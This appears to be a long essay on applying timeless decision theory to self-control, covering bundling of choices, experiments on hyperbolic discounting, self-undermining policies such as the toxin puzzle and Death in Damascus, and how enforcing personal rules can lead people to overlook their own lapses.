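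## Treating one choice as a choice for all similar occasions

Someone can apply TDT to her own life without a predictor or a copy of her mind. If she is tempted by a biscuit today, she will probably be tempted by another tomorrow, and will reason about it in much the same way. Some readers of Yudkowsky's work concluded that their later selves could serve as the copy.

### A diet based on TDT

Zvi Mowshowitz describes one attempt at this in the LessWrong post *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT*. He used to stop for garlic knots at a pizza shop on his walk home from class. One order made almost no difference to his weight, and any benefit from skipping it was far in the future. One day he asked himself whether he would give up the knots if he could have the full effect of never having bought them that same day. He was sure he would, and he never stopped there for a snack again.

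He then set a limit for each meal and cut his meals from three a day to two. When he was tempted, he reminded himself that he would make the same decision next time, so he was deciding what he would always do in that situation. A commenter on the post applied the same reasoning to the doughnuts at work. One 180-calorie doughnut every working day adds about 13 pounds in a year, so the commenter weighed a year of doughnuts against 13 pounds as if both would arrive immediately.

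One success is weak evidence for the method. Mowshowitz says diets like his almost never work, and he credits his own success partly to unusual willpower and a liking for rules.

Another post, *TDT for Humans*, turns the method into a general rule that whenever you make a decision, you should commit yourself to making the same one in all conceptually similar situations. A commenter preferred to treat this as a prediction rather than a commitment, saying that you already will make the same decision in those situations, so you should notice this and weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the whole series.

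### A whole series at stake

Ainslie came to a similar view by studying hyperbolic discounting. In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), he argues that willpower comes from seeing a present choice as a test case for later ones. If a person gives in, she has reason to expect to give in again, so she loses some of the benefit she expected from all her later restraint. The prospect of that loss gives her a motive to hold out.

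He predicts that people will be more patient when they choose for a whole series at once, which he calls bundling. He also predicts that seeing today's choice as a test case will be enough to bundle choices that are really separate.

The effect of bundling follows from the shape of the discount curve. Suppose the woman who can have 50 now or 100 in a day and a half will face the same choice five times, five days apart. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* sets out the additive model, in which a series is worth the sum of its discounted rewards.

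| When the 50 is due | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50/1 = 50 | 100/2.5 = 40 |
| In 5 days | 50/6 ≈ 8.33 | 100/7.5 ≈ 13.33 |
| In 10 days | 50/11 ≈ 4.55 | 100/12.5 = 8 |
| In 15 days | 50/16 ≈ 3.13 | 100/17.5 ≈ 5.71 |
| In 20 days | 50/21 ≈ 2.38 | 100/22.5 ≈ 4.44 |
| All five | 68.4 | 71.5 |

She prefers the 50 if she considers only today's choice, but prefers the five larger rewards to the five smaller ones. An exponential discounter would make the same choice either way, because the ratio between the two rewards is the same in every row.

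There is another option that she likes even better, which is to take the 50 today and wait on the other four occasions.

| | She waits on the later four | She takes the 50 on the later four |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the 50 today | 81.5 | 68.4 |
| She waits today | 71.5 | 58.4 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma between her present and later selves. Whatever she does later, taking the 50 today is worth 10 more to her now, but always taking the 50 is worse than always waiting. Ainslie illustrates the problem with a game for a lecture audience. Each person in turn says "cooperate", which earns everyone a dime, or "defect", which earns the speaker alone a dollar. Giving up the dollar makes sense only if the speaker expects later players to follow her example.

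The same is true of the 100. Waiting today costs her 10, and waiting on all four later occasions would gain her about 13.1. So waiting today is worthwhile only if it makes her at least 76 percentage points more likely to wait on each later occasion. If the series had twenty choices instead of five, 38 points would be enough.

### Experiments on bundling

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea in 2001. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes how the experimenters first found a pair of sums for each participant that produced a preference reversal. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger in six days, but preferred the larger in 16 days to the smaller in 10. The experimenters then offered the immediate choice again and explained that the participant would face it on four more occasions, ten days apart.

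When participants were free to choose differently each time, 33 per cent switched to the larger sum. In another group, the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of how the participant would choose every time, and 46 per cent switched. A third group had to make a single choice for all five occasions, and 84 per cent chose the larger sums.

The 33 per cent suggests that just thinking about a series can make some people more patient. But some of those switches may have been ordinary wavering, since the experimenters had picked sums on which each person had been impatient. The rise from 33 to 46 per cent is what Ainslie would predict, but it was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that suggesting a link adds anything. A later study of cigarette smokers, *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025),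 offers some support. The smokers became significantly more patient when experimenters merely suggested that people tend to go on choosing as they began.

The 84 per cent figure is good evidence that people respond to the combined value of a series of rewards. Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats do too, choosing the larger, later reward more often when one choice settled three trials. But the 84 per cent figure cannot show that people treat a choice as a precedent, because the third group didn't have to guess what they would do later. Choosing the larger sums also protected them from their own future impatience, which is a benefit in itself.

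Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that thinking about a series can have the opposite effect. They offered students a free rental of either a highbrow or a lowbrow film. Of those who thought they were choosing only once, 57.5 per cent picked a lowbrow film, compared with 80 per cent of those who expected to choose again the next week. With magazines, the share choosing a lowbrow title rose from 53 to 83 per cent.

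Khan and Dhar argue that people indulge now because they expect to be good later. In a separate test, 67 per cent of participants predicted they would choose a highbrow magazine the following week, but only 36 per cent of a comparable group did so. These participants were counting on the 81.5 in the table above, the case where today is an exception. Kirby and Guastello's participants were offered the same sums of money every time, which may have made it harder to imagine choosing differently. Bundling seems to help only people who believe that today's choice predicts later ones.

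### Three links between today and tomorrow

Bénabou and Tirole find Ainslie "elusive" on why a choice on one occasion should indicate anything about choices on similar occasions. At least three links are possible, and in ordinary life they usually occur together.

One way that similar choices can be linked is through a shared computation. If a dieter reasons today that a single biscuit can't matter, and reasons from the same premises tomorrow, she will reach the same conclusion. Neither choice need influence the other, just as two calculators can both work out 678 × 987 without affecting each other.

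A choice also affects later ones by giving a person evidence about herself. The dieter remembers giving in, concludes that she is someone who gives in, and sees less point in resisting next time. Ainslie interprets Newcomb's problem in this way. The predictor is the person herself, and the opaque box holds the rewards she expects from a lifetime of restraint. If she knows that she usually gives in, she doesn't expect those rewards, so the box is empty.

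Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, asks whether such evidence is accurate. In one experiment he mentions, people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they thought this indicated a strong heart. But holding on for that reason makes endurance a worse sign of a strong heart. Holton suggests that resisting temptation may be different, because a person who refrains from smoking in order to see herself as someone who can refrain really is refraining. Still, this evidence can influence her later choices only if she notices and remembers what she did. Many people also seem unaware of the link between present and future choices. When Ainslie asked people trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes.

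The remaining link is habit. Someone who eats a biscuit with every cup of tea will come to think of biscuits when she has the next cup. This doesn't depend on remembering particular occasions. Wang and Monterosso note that people with amnesia form habits normally, although their memory for events is severely impaired. A dieter with amnesia could therefore become a habitual biscuit eater without learning anything about herself from her lapses.

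Ainslie and Monterosso use a story about a smoker who wants to quit to argue that refusing a cigarette normally matters because of the precedent it sets. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Lecture audiences agree that she then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. They say the same if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today.

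The story shows that some link matters, but not which one. If tomorrow's smoking is settled, it doesn't depend on the smoker's reasoning, her opinion of herself or her habits, so the angel removes all three links at once. Khan and Dhar tested a realistic version of the angel's good news. They offered participants a cookie or a plain yoghurt and told some of them that they would get a yoghurt the following week. In this group, 90 per cent took the cookie, compared with 70 per cent of those who would have a free choice the following week and 47.5 per cent of those who expected no second choice.

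For TDT to treat one choice as a choice for all similar occasions, the choices need only come from the same computation. A causal decision theorist can already allow for habit and self-image, because today's act affects both. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post therefore objected that a dieter need only notice that she is following a strategy of eating too much every day: "You don't need TDT to see that". This seems right about most of what dieters gain from the method. The theories differ if the dieter will forget today's biscuit and eating it will leave no trace of a habit. A causal theorist then eats it, but a TDT reasoner who expects to go through the same reasoning tomorrow still compares always eating with always refusing. We can't tell from the experiments above how much of the connection between a real person's choices comes from shared computation alone.

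One objection in the same discussion was that a hyperbolic discounter's preferences change over time, so her different selves may not be running the same computation. But whenever a 50 falls due, she applies the same formula to the same offer, so her tempted selves are more like one another than like the self who planned ten days ahead.

The occasions do differ in how many choices remain. By the third of the five choices, the remaining smaller rewards are worth 62.9 together and the larger ones 61.3, so she would go back to taking the 50. If she foresees this at the start, only her first two choices are still linked. Two are too few to make waiting worthwhile, so she takes the 50 straight away. This is less of a problem for eating, since nobody knows which biscuit will be the last.

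### Will tomorrow's self reason in the same way?

*TDT for Humans* raises three objections to using TDT in daily life. The first is that a person's motives shift, so a decision made in one mood may not bind them in the next. The post compares a person to a loose confederation of "spirits", each serving a need such as hunger or friendship, with only one or two in charge at a time. For example, its author was in a combative mood for a day after watching a whole season of *Game of Thrones* on a long flight.

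A commenter added that conscious decisions are unusual, because even a dieter eats most of the time without deliberating. The doughnut commenter had the same trouble, and would decide against a doughnut, then walk to the cafeteria and buy one. That person responded by stopping and refusing to do anything until the urge passed, which over time replaced the old routine. The post recommends making the same choice in many moods, to reconcile most of one's motives to it. These are sensible ways to make later choices more alike, but needing them implies that the choices were not already outputs of one computation.

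The second objection concerns the word "similar". A dieter can keep her commitment and still eat the biscuit if she decides that today is a birthday, or that a broken biscuit is a different case. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, sees the same weakness in his own account. A person who can convince herself that "today is special" may indulge without expecting to do so again. The dieter has a reason to look for such an excuse every day, because an exception that applies only to that day is worth 81.5 to her, against 71.5 for waiting every time (see the table above).

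TDT doesn't specify which differences between situations should count. *Notes on Can You Control the Past* points out that this is partly up to the reasoner. Her decision algorithm is only a small part of her, and she can choose how much detail it takes into account. Many more occasions will share the computation if she asks only whether this is food between meals than if she also considers the weather and her latest train of thought.

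People seem to sort choices into categories in roughly this way. Khan and Dhar found that expecting to choose a snack again raised the share of people taking a cookie from 57 to 83.3 per cent, while expecting to choose a film had no significant effect. Stating a boundary in advance makes it harder to redraw, but according to the post, no statement can cover everything that might later seem relevant. What seems relevant also depends on what the person notices.

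The third objection is that every act changes the person who performs it. Choosing something once makes it more familiar and less frightening, whether or not she wants that, so she is slightly different when she faces the next choice. For a strict TDT reasoner, this means the two choices have less computation in common. It also gives her an ordinary causal reason to choose well, since each good choice may make the next one easier.

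### The ten per cent version

The post builds its weaker version of TDT on that effect. Suppose going to the gym takes her 100 units of willpower on the first day, 90 on the second, 80 on the third and so on. After ten visits she has used 550 units, and from then on going takes no willpower. The post therefore advises treating each decision as if it had a tenth of the value of making the same decision indefinitely. A single refusal then counts as 10 pounds of weight loss instead of 100.

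The ten per cent figure is only illustrative, and one commenter thought one per cent was closer to their own experience. Another did yoga every day until it became easy, then got bored and stopped.

A link this weak may not be enough to overcome a strong temptation. If waiting once made the woman in the earlier example only ten percentage points more likely to wait each later time, she would need a series of more than 30,000 choices, lasting over 400 years, for it to be worth giving up the first 50. She discounts so steeply that she would also need the later choices to become easier, or some other reason to wait.

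A commenter raised a further objection, which the weaker version does help with. If every act shows what kind of person you are, each one can feel overwhelmingly important. Someone who misses the gym once may decide that she is a person who doesn't go, feel ashamed and find it harder to go back. The commenter thought that many people in this position first need to learn the opposite of TDT, that they have only missed one session. Saying that a choice today makes similar choices more likely would be more accurate and less fatalistic.

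An experiment that Wang and Monterosso describe suggests that bad precedents may count for more than good ones. Pairs of players were cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters falsely told them that their partner had defected. Cooperation took many rounds to recover. When the experimenters falsely told players who were both defecting that their partner had cooperated, the effect lasted only one round. The game involved two people, so it is only an analogy for one person's choices over time. But if the analogy holds, a dieter who treats each biscuit as a choice about her whole diet risks losing more from one lapse than she gains from one success.

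### Predicting and deciding

The weaker version still leaves open whether the dieter should think of her later choices as things she predicts or decides. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes the two by the reasons a person uses. You may predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because you want to save your strength. Either way you expect to lose. But when you predict, you use evidence to answer whether you will lose, whereas when you decide, you answer whether to lose by considering what you think counts in favour of it. Evidence that you will do something, however strong, is therefore not a decision to do it.

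The commenter who told dieters to notice that they "already will" choose the same way was offering a prediction. A dieter can use it to judge how much is at stake, but not to decide whether to eat the biscuit. If she bases it on a poor record, it may even discourage her, because she can conclude, as with the angel's bad news, that she will keep eating biscuits whatever she does today.

Hieronymi's distinction shows what is wrong with that conclusion. A future choice can be certain without being "impervious" to decision. Someone may be sure she will marry her partner because she is sure how she will decide, but she still has to decide. In the same way, a dieter's forecast that she will go on eating biscuits may be well founded and still depend on decisions she has yet to make.

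Hieronymi doesn't think people should ignore such forecasts. A reviewer who knows he will never finish a review should decline to write it. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), gives the example of someone who expects to say something cruel if she phones her mother, and so arguably should not call. But he considers the worry that it is evasive to use a prediction of one's own voluntary conduct as an excuse.

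Hieronymi quotes White's example of a bad excuse. A man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet doubts that he will stick to it long enough to do much good, so he sees little point in passing up the pizza at lunch. White holds that people should not use their expected failings to gain benefits they would have to give up if they were stronger. Hieronymi says instead that a second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons one would want to act on. The man could reasonably ask for an easier diet he is more likely to keep.

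TDT gives another reason against the pizza. The man treats his later failures as fixed while he decides on lunch, although the same reasoning may produce all of them. Khan and Dhar's participants made the opposite mistake, treating their later restraint as fixed while they indulged. In both cases, a TDT reasoner would let the forecast vary with the decision. How much it should vary depends on how closely the person's choices are connected, and her past record is evidence of that. If she has often refused a biscuit one day and eaten one the next, she shouldn't treat refusing today as refusing for good.

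## Different ways a policy can undermine itself

A policy is self-undermining if adopting or enforcing it removes a condition it needs to work. Even a dieter who chooses one rule for all similar occasions can choose a rule like this. For example, a penalty for each biscuit she notices eating undermines itself if it leads her to notice fewer of them.

Philosophers and game theorists have described several other ways a rule can turn out badly for the person who follows it. The differences matter because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A further penalty for backing out might help the dieter if she can't bring herself to skip dessert, but if she has stopped noticing her slips, it will probably give her one more reason not to look.

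### Following a theory to a worse result

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called a theory directly self-defeating if people who successfully follow it are certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if they had not followed it. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, uses an example that Brian Hedden adapted from Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is fervently left-wing but knows he will be just as fervently right-wing by middle age. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both gifts, their effects cancel out.

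| What he does | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only to the left | 1st | 4th |
| Gives nothing | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both sides | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives only to the right | 4th | 1st |

According to present aim theory, people should do whatever best satisfies the preferences they have at the time. At 20 he therefore signs, because he prefers to sign no matter what he does later. At 60 he gives to the right for the same reason. By following the theory perfectly, he spends his whole $100,000 inheritance on gifts that cancel out, although at both ages he would rather have given nothing.

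Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people do worse by its standards when they try to follow it. Someone who always aims at what is best for herself will have no real friends, and so will have a worse life. Many philosophers respond that a theory can correctly identify the best acts without being a good day-to-day guide. This response doesn't help the nobleman, who succeeded in following his theory, knew all the relevant facts, and made no error of reasoning.

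### Is self-defeat a reason to reject a theory?

Philosophers often reject a theory as soon as they have shown that it is self-defeating. Fullhart thinks this is a mistake. One charge against such theories is that they are inconsistent, and he sets out the argument as follows:

1. A theory is inconsistent if there are situations in which people will have done something they ought not to do, according to the theory, whatever they do.
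2. If a theory is self-defeating, there are such situations.
3. So self-defeating theories are inconsistent.

The second premise depends on the assumption that a whole series of acts can be wrong. Under present aim theory, the nobleman ought to sign at 20 and ought to give to the right at 60. If we add that he ought not to make the pair of gifts, since making neither would be better, he can't avoid doing something wrong. Fullhart thinks one could plausibly reject this addition. Hedden rejects it, arguing that a person's options at any time are only the decisions she can make at that time, and the nobleman can never decide for both ages at once.

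If we do accept the assumption, Fullhart's response is to reject the first premise. When we judge that the nobleman ought to sign, we compare signing with not signing, and treat whatever he does at 60 as part of the circumstances. When we judge that he ought not to make both gifts, we compare making both with making neither. The alternatives differ, so both judgements can be true. Fullhart calls these the Act Perspective and the Pattern Perspective. They correspond roughly to act-level and policy-level reasoning, although a policy also covers observations that the reasoner never makes.

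A critic can accept all this and still object that the nobleman gets no usable advice, because he can't act on both judgements. Fullhart replies that only the Act Perspective should guide action. He imagines parents who promise their teenager a car for finishing 1,000 chores over the summer, and nothing for finishing 999. She would somewhat rather do all the chores and get the car than do none, but she hates chores and will face temptation all summer.

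Finishing the chores would be a better pattern of action for her than never starting, but Fullhart thinks she should go out on the lake with her friends because she will very probably slip at some point. Even if she had a 99.9 per cent chance of completing each chore, she would have only about a 37 per cent chance of completing them all. He compares the two perspectives to advisers who share her values, and thinks she should listen to the one who takes into account what she is likely to do later.

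People are not let off entirely, because the Pattern Perspective still matters for blame, as it does for White's dieter with his pizza. Fullhart discusses Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to comment on a student's job talk and could easily do it, but knows that if he agrees, he will watch James Bond films instead. Fullhart thinks the professor should decline so that a more punctual colleague can help, and that the student can still blame him for not doing work he could easily have done.

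Gauthier and McClennen judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts, so they would deny that the better-informed adviser always gives the better advice. Fullhart could answer that their approach shows which habits of thought are useful, not which acts are right.

TDT supports a stronger reply, because it challenges what Fullhart counts as information. Fullhart says the Pattern Perspective goes wrong in a prisoner's dilemma because the prisoners act independently. But if the prisoners are copies running the same computation, they don't act independently. The same reasoning settles both choices, so neither prisoner can find out what the other will do and hold it fixed while she decides. An adviser who tells her to take the other's choice as given has therefore misunderstood her situation.

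The reply holds only to the extent that the choices are linked. If the teenager abandons her 612th chore because she is tired and the lake looks inviting, she probably couldn't have prevented this by reasoning differently in June, so Fullhart seems right about her.

His defence does not extend to policies. A theory about what people ought to do could be true no matter how badly things go for those who follow it, but a person adopts a policy for its results. If the policy serves her aims worse than another she could adopt, she has a reason to drop it.

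### A plan the later self has no reason to carry out

Some plans would benefit a planner if she could count on herself to carry them out, but she knows she will have no reason to. The clearest case is in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), where a person earns a million dollars if a brain scanner detects at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon.

If you plan to form the intention to drink and then change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. The contract rules out giving yourself a separate reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. It also rules out hypnosis and forgetting the main facts of the situation.

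Kavka attributes the difficulty to the nature of intentions, which he thinks are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. If an intention were instead a command you could give yourself at midnight, you would easily earn the money. The money gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, so you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In the same way, you can't make yourself believe something just because you want to.

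Dynamic inconsistency usually involves preferences that change over time, but the toxin puzzle doesn't require such a change. Your preference for avoiding a pointless illness is the same at midnight as it is in the afternoon.

According to *On the Rationalist*, solving the puzzle requires showing that you can form the intention, that you can drink the toxin, or that drinking it is rational. Gauthier and McClennen argue that it is rational. A UDT reasoner would agree, because the scanner's reading depends on the same policy as the drinking, much as the driver's judgement depends on whether the hitchhiker will pay. She would accept a day of illness to earn a million dollars. But if Kavka is right about intentions, many people who accept this argument still won't earn the money, because at midnight they won't really expect to drink.

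The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some people could succeed through superstition. They might fear that keeping the million without drinking would jinx them. This fear would make them confident that they will drink, so they could form the intention. Nobody can plan to rely on such a fear, although people may often get through similar situations this way.

### An option that looks worse once you expect to choose it

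Expecting to drink the toxin would help you earn the money, but in other cases, expecting to choose something is a reason not to choose it. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) introduced the standard example, Death in Damascus. Death will come for you tomorrow, and he has already decided to go to the city where he predicts you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If you expect to stay, you should expect to meet him in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but once you resolve to flee, Damascus looks safer.

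An option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that you choose it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem, according to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990). In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz objects that decision rules based on ratifiability often give no answer in the cases that led philosophers to propose them.

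The traveller can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, assume that Death can predict only the probabilities. Let p be the probability that the traveller stays in Damascus, and let survival be worth 10. Then

value of staying = 10 × (1 − p)

value of fleeing = 10 × p

These are equal only when p is one half, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best one, because the policy as a whole is worth 20 × p × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 5 when p is one half.

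In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy and the best policy come apart. Bell and colleagues use a version with 5 in the transparent box and a prize of 10 in the opaque one. If p is now the probability of taking one box, and the predictor again responds to the probabilities, then

value of taking one box = 10 × p

value of taking both = 10 × p + 5

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever the probability p of taking one box, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time. But a policy is worth 5 + 5 × p overall, so always taking one box is worth 10, compared with 5 for always taking both.

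Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based reinforcement learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Such a program estimates how much reward each action brings, revises the estimates as it gains experience, and increasingly picks the action with the highest one. If it settled on a policy under which it sometimes took an action that brought less reward than another, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and it would move away from that policy.

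The theorem assumes that the estimates become accurate once the policy settles, and that in the long run the program almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Under these conditions, the program can never settle on taking one box, and it may not settle at all. One common kind of learner favours a single action and only occasionally tries the others, so it can never settle on the fair coin in Death in Damascus.

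Human deliberation can become unstable in a similar way. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with a side bet on the prediction. A person who tentatively decides to take one box becomes more confident that she will, which makes taking both boxes look better. The paper also discusses a response from Spencer and Wells, who would exclude decision rules that rely on quantities the chooser can't keep stable while she deliberates.

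The woman who can have 50 now or 100 later faces the same problem over her five choices. Waiting every time is not ratifiable if she treats her later choices as given, because once she is sure she will wait in those, she would rather make an exception today.

### Stable patterns that pay badly

Always taking both boxes is stable, because someone who expects to do it has no reason to change, but it pays half as much as always taking one. The 2026 LessWrong post *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* describes how one person can keep herself in a similar position without a predictor. It treats her self at each moment as a separate player, who picks the action with the best expected total reward given what she believes her later selves will do.

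The post gives the example of Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and keeps staying up late. Going to bed early would help him get more done the next day, but he doesn't believe he will work hard even if he is rested, so he sees no point in it.

A simple numerical example shows the same thing. Suppose a person chooses every day between three actions that give rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, so receiving the same reward every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times that reward. She has always chosen 2, and she believes that if she ever chooses anything else, all her later selves will choose 0.

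| What she does | Value to her today |
|---|---|
| 2 every day | 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 |
| 3 today, then 0 for ever | 3 |
| 3 every day | 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 |

Given what she believes, she should choose 2. Her later selves believe the same and also choose 2, so she is right about what they will do. She gets a third less than she could, and she never learns this from experience because she would have to choose something else to see what happens next. She discounts exponentially and her preferences never reverse, so the loss comes entirely from what she expects of herself.

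A UDT 1.1 reasoner would avoid the trap by comparing whole policies and choosing 3 every day. A UDT 1.0 reasoner could fall into it, just as she can end up pressing the red button twice.

### Threats nobody would carry out

The person who always chooses 2 is responding to a threat that her later selves will punish her by choosing 0 if she ever chooses 3. A threat is credible if the person who has to carry it out would have reason to do so once somebody tested it, and this one is not credible. Suppose she chooses 3 one day, so that the next day's self has to choose 0 as a punishment. If all the selves after that will choose 0 whatever the next day's self does, she gets 3 by choosing 3 and nothing by choosing 0. She would choose 3, and so would each self after her.

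A milder punishment, choosing 0 for one day and then returning to 2, also fails. Punishing herself today is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while choosing 3 and leaving the punishment to tomorrow's self is worth 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4. She therefore puts it off, and tomorrow's self has the same reason to do so.

No punishment would be credible here. Suppose no self could gain by departing alone from a pattern of behaviour, whatever had happened before. Let V be the lowest value that any self could face under it. A self facing V can always choose 3 today and still have at least 0.8 × V to come. Since she can't gain by departing, V must be at least 3 + 0.8 × V, which means that V is at least 15. Only choosing 3 every day yields that much, so every other pattern depends on a threat that some self would refuse to carry out.

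Game theorists call a set of strategies that passes this test a subgame perfect equilibrium. No player could gain by changing her own strategy at any point, even one reached only after somebody has departed from the pattern. The LessWrong post argues that the test is flawed. If the selves can commit to a whole policy at the beginning, as in UDT 1.1, they can also commit to threats. If they reconsider after each departure, the test leaves out people who keep punishing when they no longer benefit from it, for example out of vengefulness.

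According to the post, the threat of punishment forever could be credible for someone whose identity was complete distrust of her future selves. That may be true of some people, but it would only make the bad pattern harder to leave. The threat also makes the policy worth less to anyone who sometimes slips. If the person in the example accidentally chose 3 on one day in ten, and really did choose 0 forever afterwards, her policy would be worth 7.5 instead of 10.

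Other threats are credible because the later self would want to carry them out. Fullhart suggests that if the nobleman kept switching sides, he could adopt a policy of giving to neither side and punish a gift to the left with a later gift to the right. He would be glad to make the later gift because he would be a right-winger again by then.

The proof above also requires all the selves to value the future in the same way, and a hyperbolic discounter's selves don't. The woman with the 50 and the 100 can realistically fear that taking the 50 once will lead her to take it every time, because she prefers the 50 whenever it is due. The dieter's penalty is less credible, because tomorrow evening she will want her dessert, and skipping it won't undo the biscuit.

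### Losing the information a policy needs

Even a credible threat fails if nobody notices the offence. Suppose the person in the numerical example would punish any departure from 2 that she noticed. If she chose 3 today and her later selves failed to notice, they would go on choosing 2. Departing would then be worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, compared with 10 for keeping to the pattern, however harsh the threatened punishment was.

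Information loss occurs when adopting or enforcing a policy makes the reasoner less likely to observe the events that the policy responds to. The nobleman, the traveller in Damascus and the person offered the toxin face a different problem, since each can know everything relevant and still do badly.

A policy can also undermine itself without any loss of information. Bell and colleagues give the example of careful driverless cars. If the cars drive carefully only on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell and treat them like any other car. But if the cars are always careful, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The cars' sensors could record each of these incidents. The dieter, by contrast, no longer has an accurate record of what she has eaten, even though she may be willing to skip dessert after every biscuit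 she remembers and may still think her rule is the best one available.

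## How enforcing a rule can stop you noticing that you broke it

The dieter who skips dessert after each biscuit she notices is enforcing what Ainslie calls a personal rule, one that a person sets for herself and nobody else enforces. To enforce it, she has to notice her lapses (breaches of the rule), remember them, and judge which occasions were alike. In *The Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie (1999) argued that this makes personal rules fragile, because people have so much at stake in what they notice that rules "motivate misperception".

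### Two motives for missing a lapse

Ainslie describes a person as having several "interests", which are patterns of thought and behaviour that persist because each brings her a particular reward. The dieter has a short-range interest in biscuits and a long-range interest in losing weight. These conflict while she is deciding whether to eat a biscuit. Once she has eaten it, not noticing the lapse can serve both interests.

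Not noticing the first biscuit brings a short-range gain, because she won't try to stop herself eating the second. It also brings a long-range gain, because it protects the expectation of future restraint that, on Ainslie's account, helps her to resist. Admitting a lapse lowers that expectation, which leaves her with less reason to resist next time.

This loss of confidence is itself a penalty, so a dieter who gave up her dessert rule would still have some motive not to look too closely at what she eats.

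Ainslie compares the dieter with a country that has threatened to go to war if a certain event occurs, and then the event occurs. Fighting would be harmful, but doing nothing would show that the country doesn't carry out its threats, so its leaders may look for a way to appear not to have detected the event. The dieter's position is more awkward, because a government can know the truth and deceive other governments, whereas she both made the threat and has to believe it. If she catches herself ignoring a biscuit she has eaten, she loses confidence anyway, so she has to ignore it without realising.

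Nobody could do this deliberately. Ainslie suggests that people learn it by trial and error, because some ways of letting their attention wander make them feel better and they repeat those without knowing why. His examples are money that disappears despite a strict budget and people who "eat like a bird" but mysteriously gain weight.

Ainslie (1992) explains in *Picoeconomics* how a person can avoid noticing a lapse without first knowing about it. She doesn't recall everything she knows about an activity at once. She starts with a label, and if the label suggests that the rest will be unpleasant, she can stop there. The dieter needs only a vague sense that this afternoon's eating is an unwelcome subject, so she never counts the biscuits.

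The evidence for this is thin. Ainslie cites surveys that found dissociative disorders, in which people cannot recall some of their own experiences, in 39 per cent of 100 patients with substance abuse problems and 41 per cent of 265 male veterans in a treatment programme. He puts the figure for the general population at about 2 per cent. But he accepts that such findings suggest only that dissociation and substance abuse are related. The usual explanation is that people dissociate to avoid intrusive memories of trauma, and Ainslie suggests that they may also do it to protect their personal rules. None of these surveys tested whether a stricter rule makes someone overlook more lapses.

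### Lapses that no longer count

A dieter can also notice a lapse and find a reason not to count it. Someone who has just broken a rule wants to stay confident in her willpower generally, so she blames something particular about the occasion. She decides, for example, that she can't resist smoking after meals or can't keep her temper with incompetent clerks. From then on she expects to fail in that situation and stops trying. Ainslie calls such a situation a lapse district, after the districts where Victorian cities tolerated vices they lacked the political will to suppress. The exception protects the rest of her rule, but each lapse in the district leads her to expect another, so the failure becomes permanent.

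A lapse district weakens the dieter's penalty much as inattention does, because both lower her detection rate, the share of lapses that she notices and can act on. If she exempts biscuits eaten after a bad day at work, she may remember every one and still let herself have dessert.

Some rules resist this better than others. Ainslie borrows the lawyers' term "bright line" for a boundary that stands out from any other someone might propose. A person giving up heroin has such a line, between some heroin and none. A dieter has to eat something, so she has to keep judging what to allow. She can permit herself a little more each time until her diet is useless, without ever clearly breaking it.

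Forgetting and lapse districts can also reinforce each other. Even if the dieter has a good excuse for a lapse, she may reject it next month and see the lapse as a precedent. Forgetting the lapse removes that danger, but Ainslie adds that it makes her more likely to forget later ones.

He expects that the more important a rule is to someone, the stronger their motive to forget breaking it. Someone who is vegetarian out of concern for world food supplies can admit to occasionally eating meat. Someone who believes that killing animals is murder has more reason to keep the same meal out of mind, because it threatens a much larger set of her beliefs. If this is right, the people most committed to a rule may be the least able to report how well they keep it.

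High stakes don't always have this effect, though. Ainslie also describes people who want so badly to quit overeating or smoking that they scrutinise every relevant choice. They risk abandoning the effort altogether after a single lapse, but they don't overlook the lapse.

### A model of the dieter's penalty

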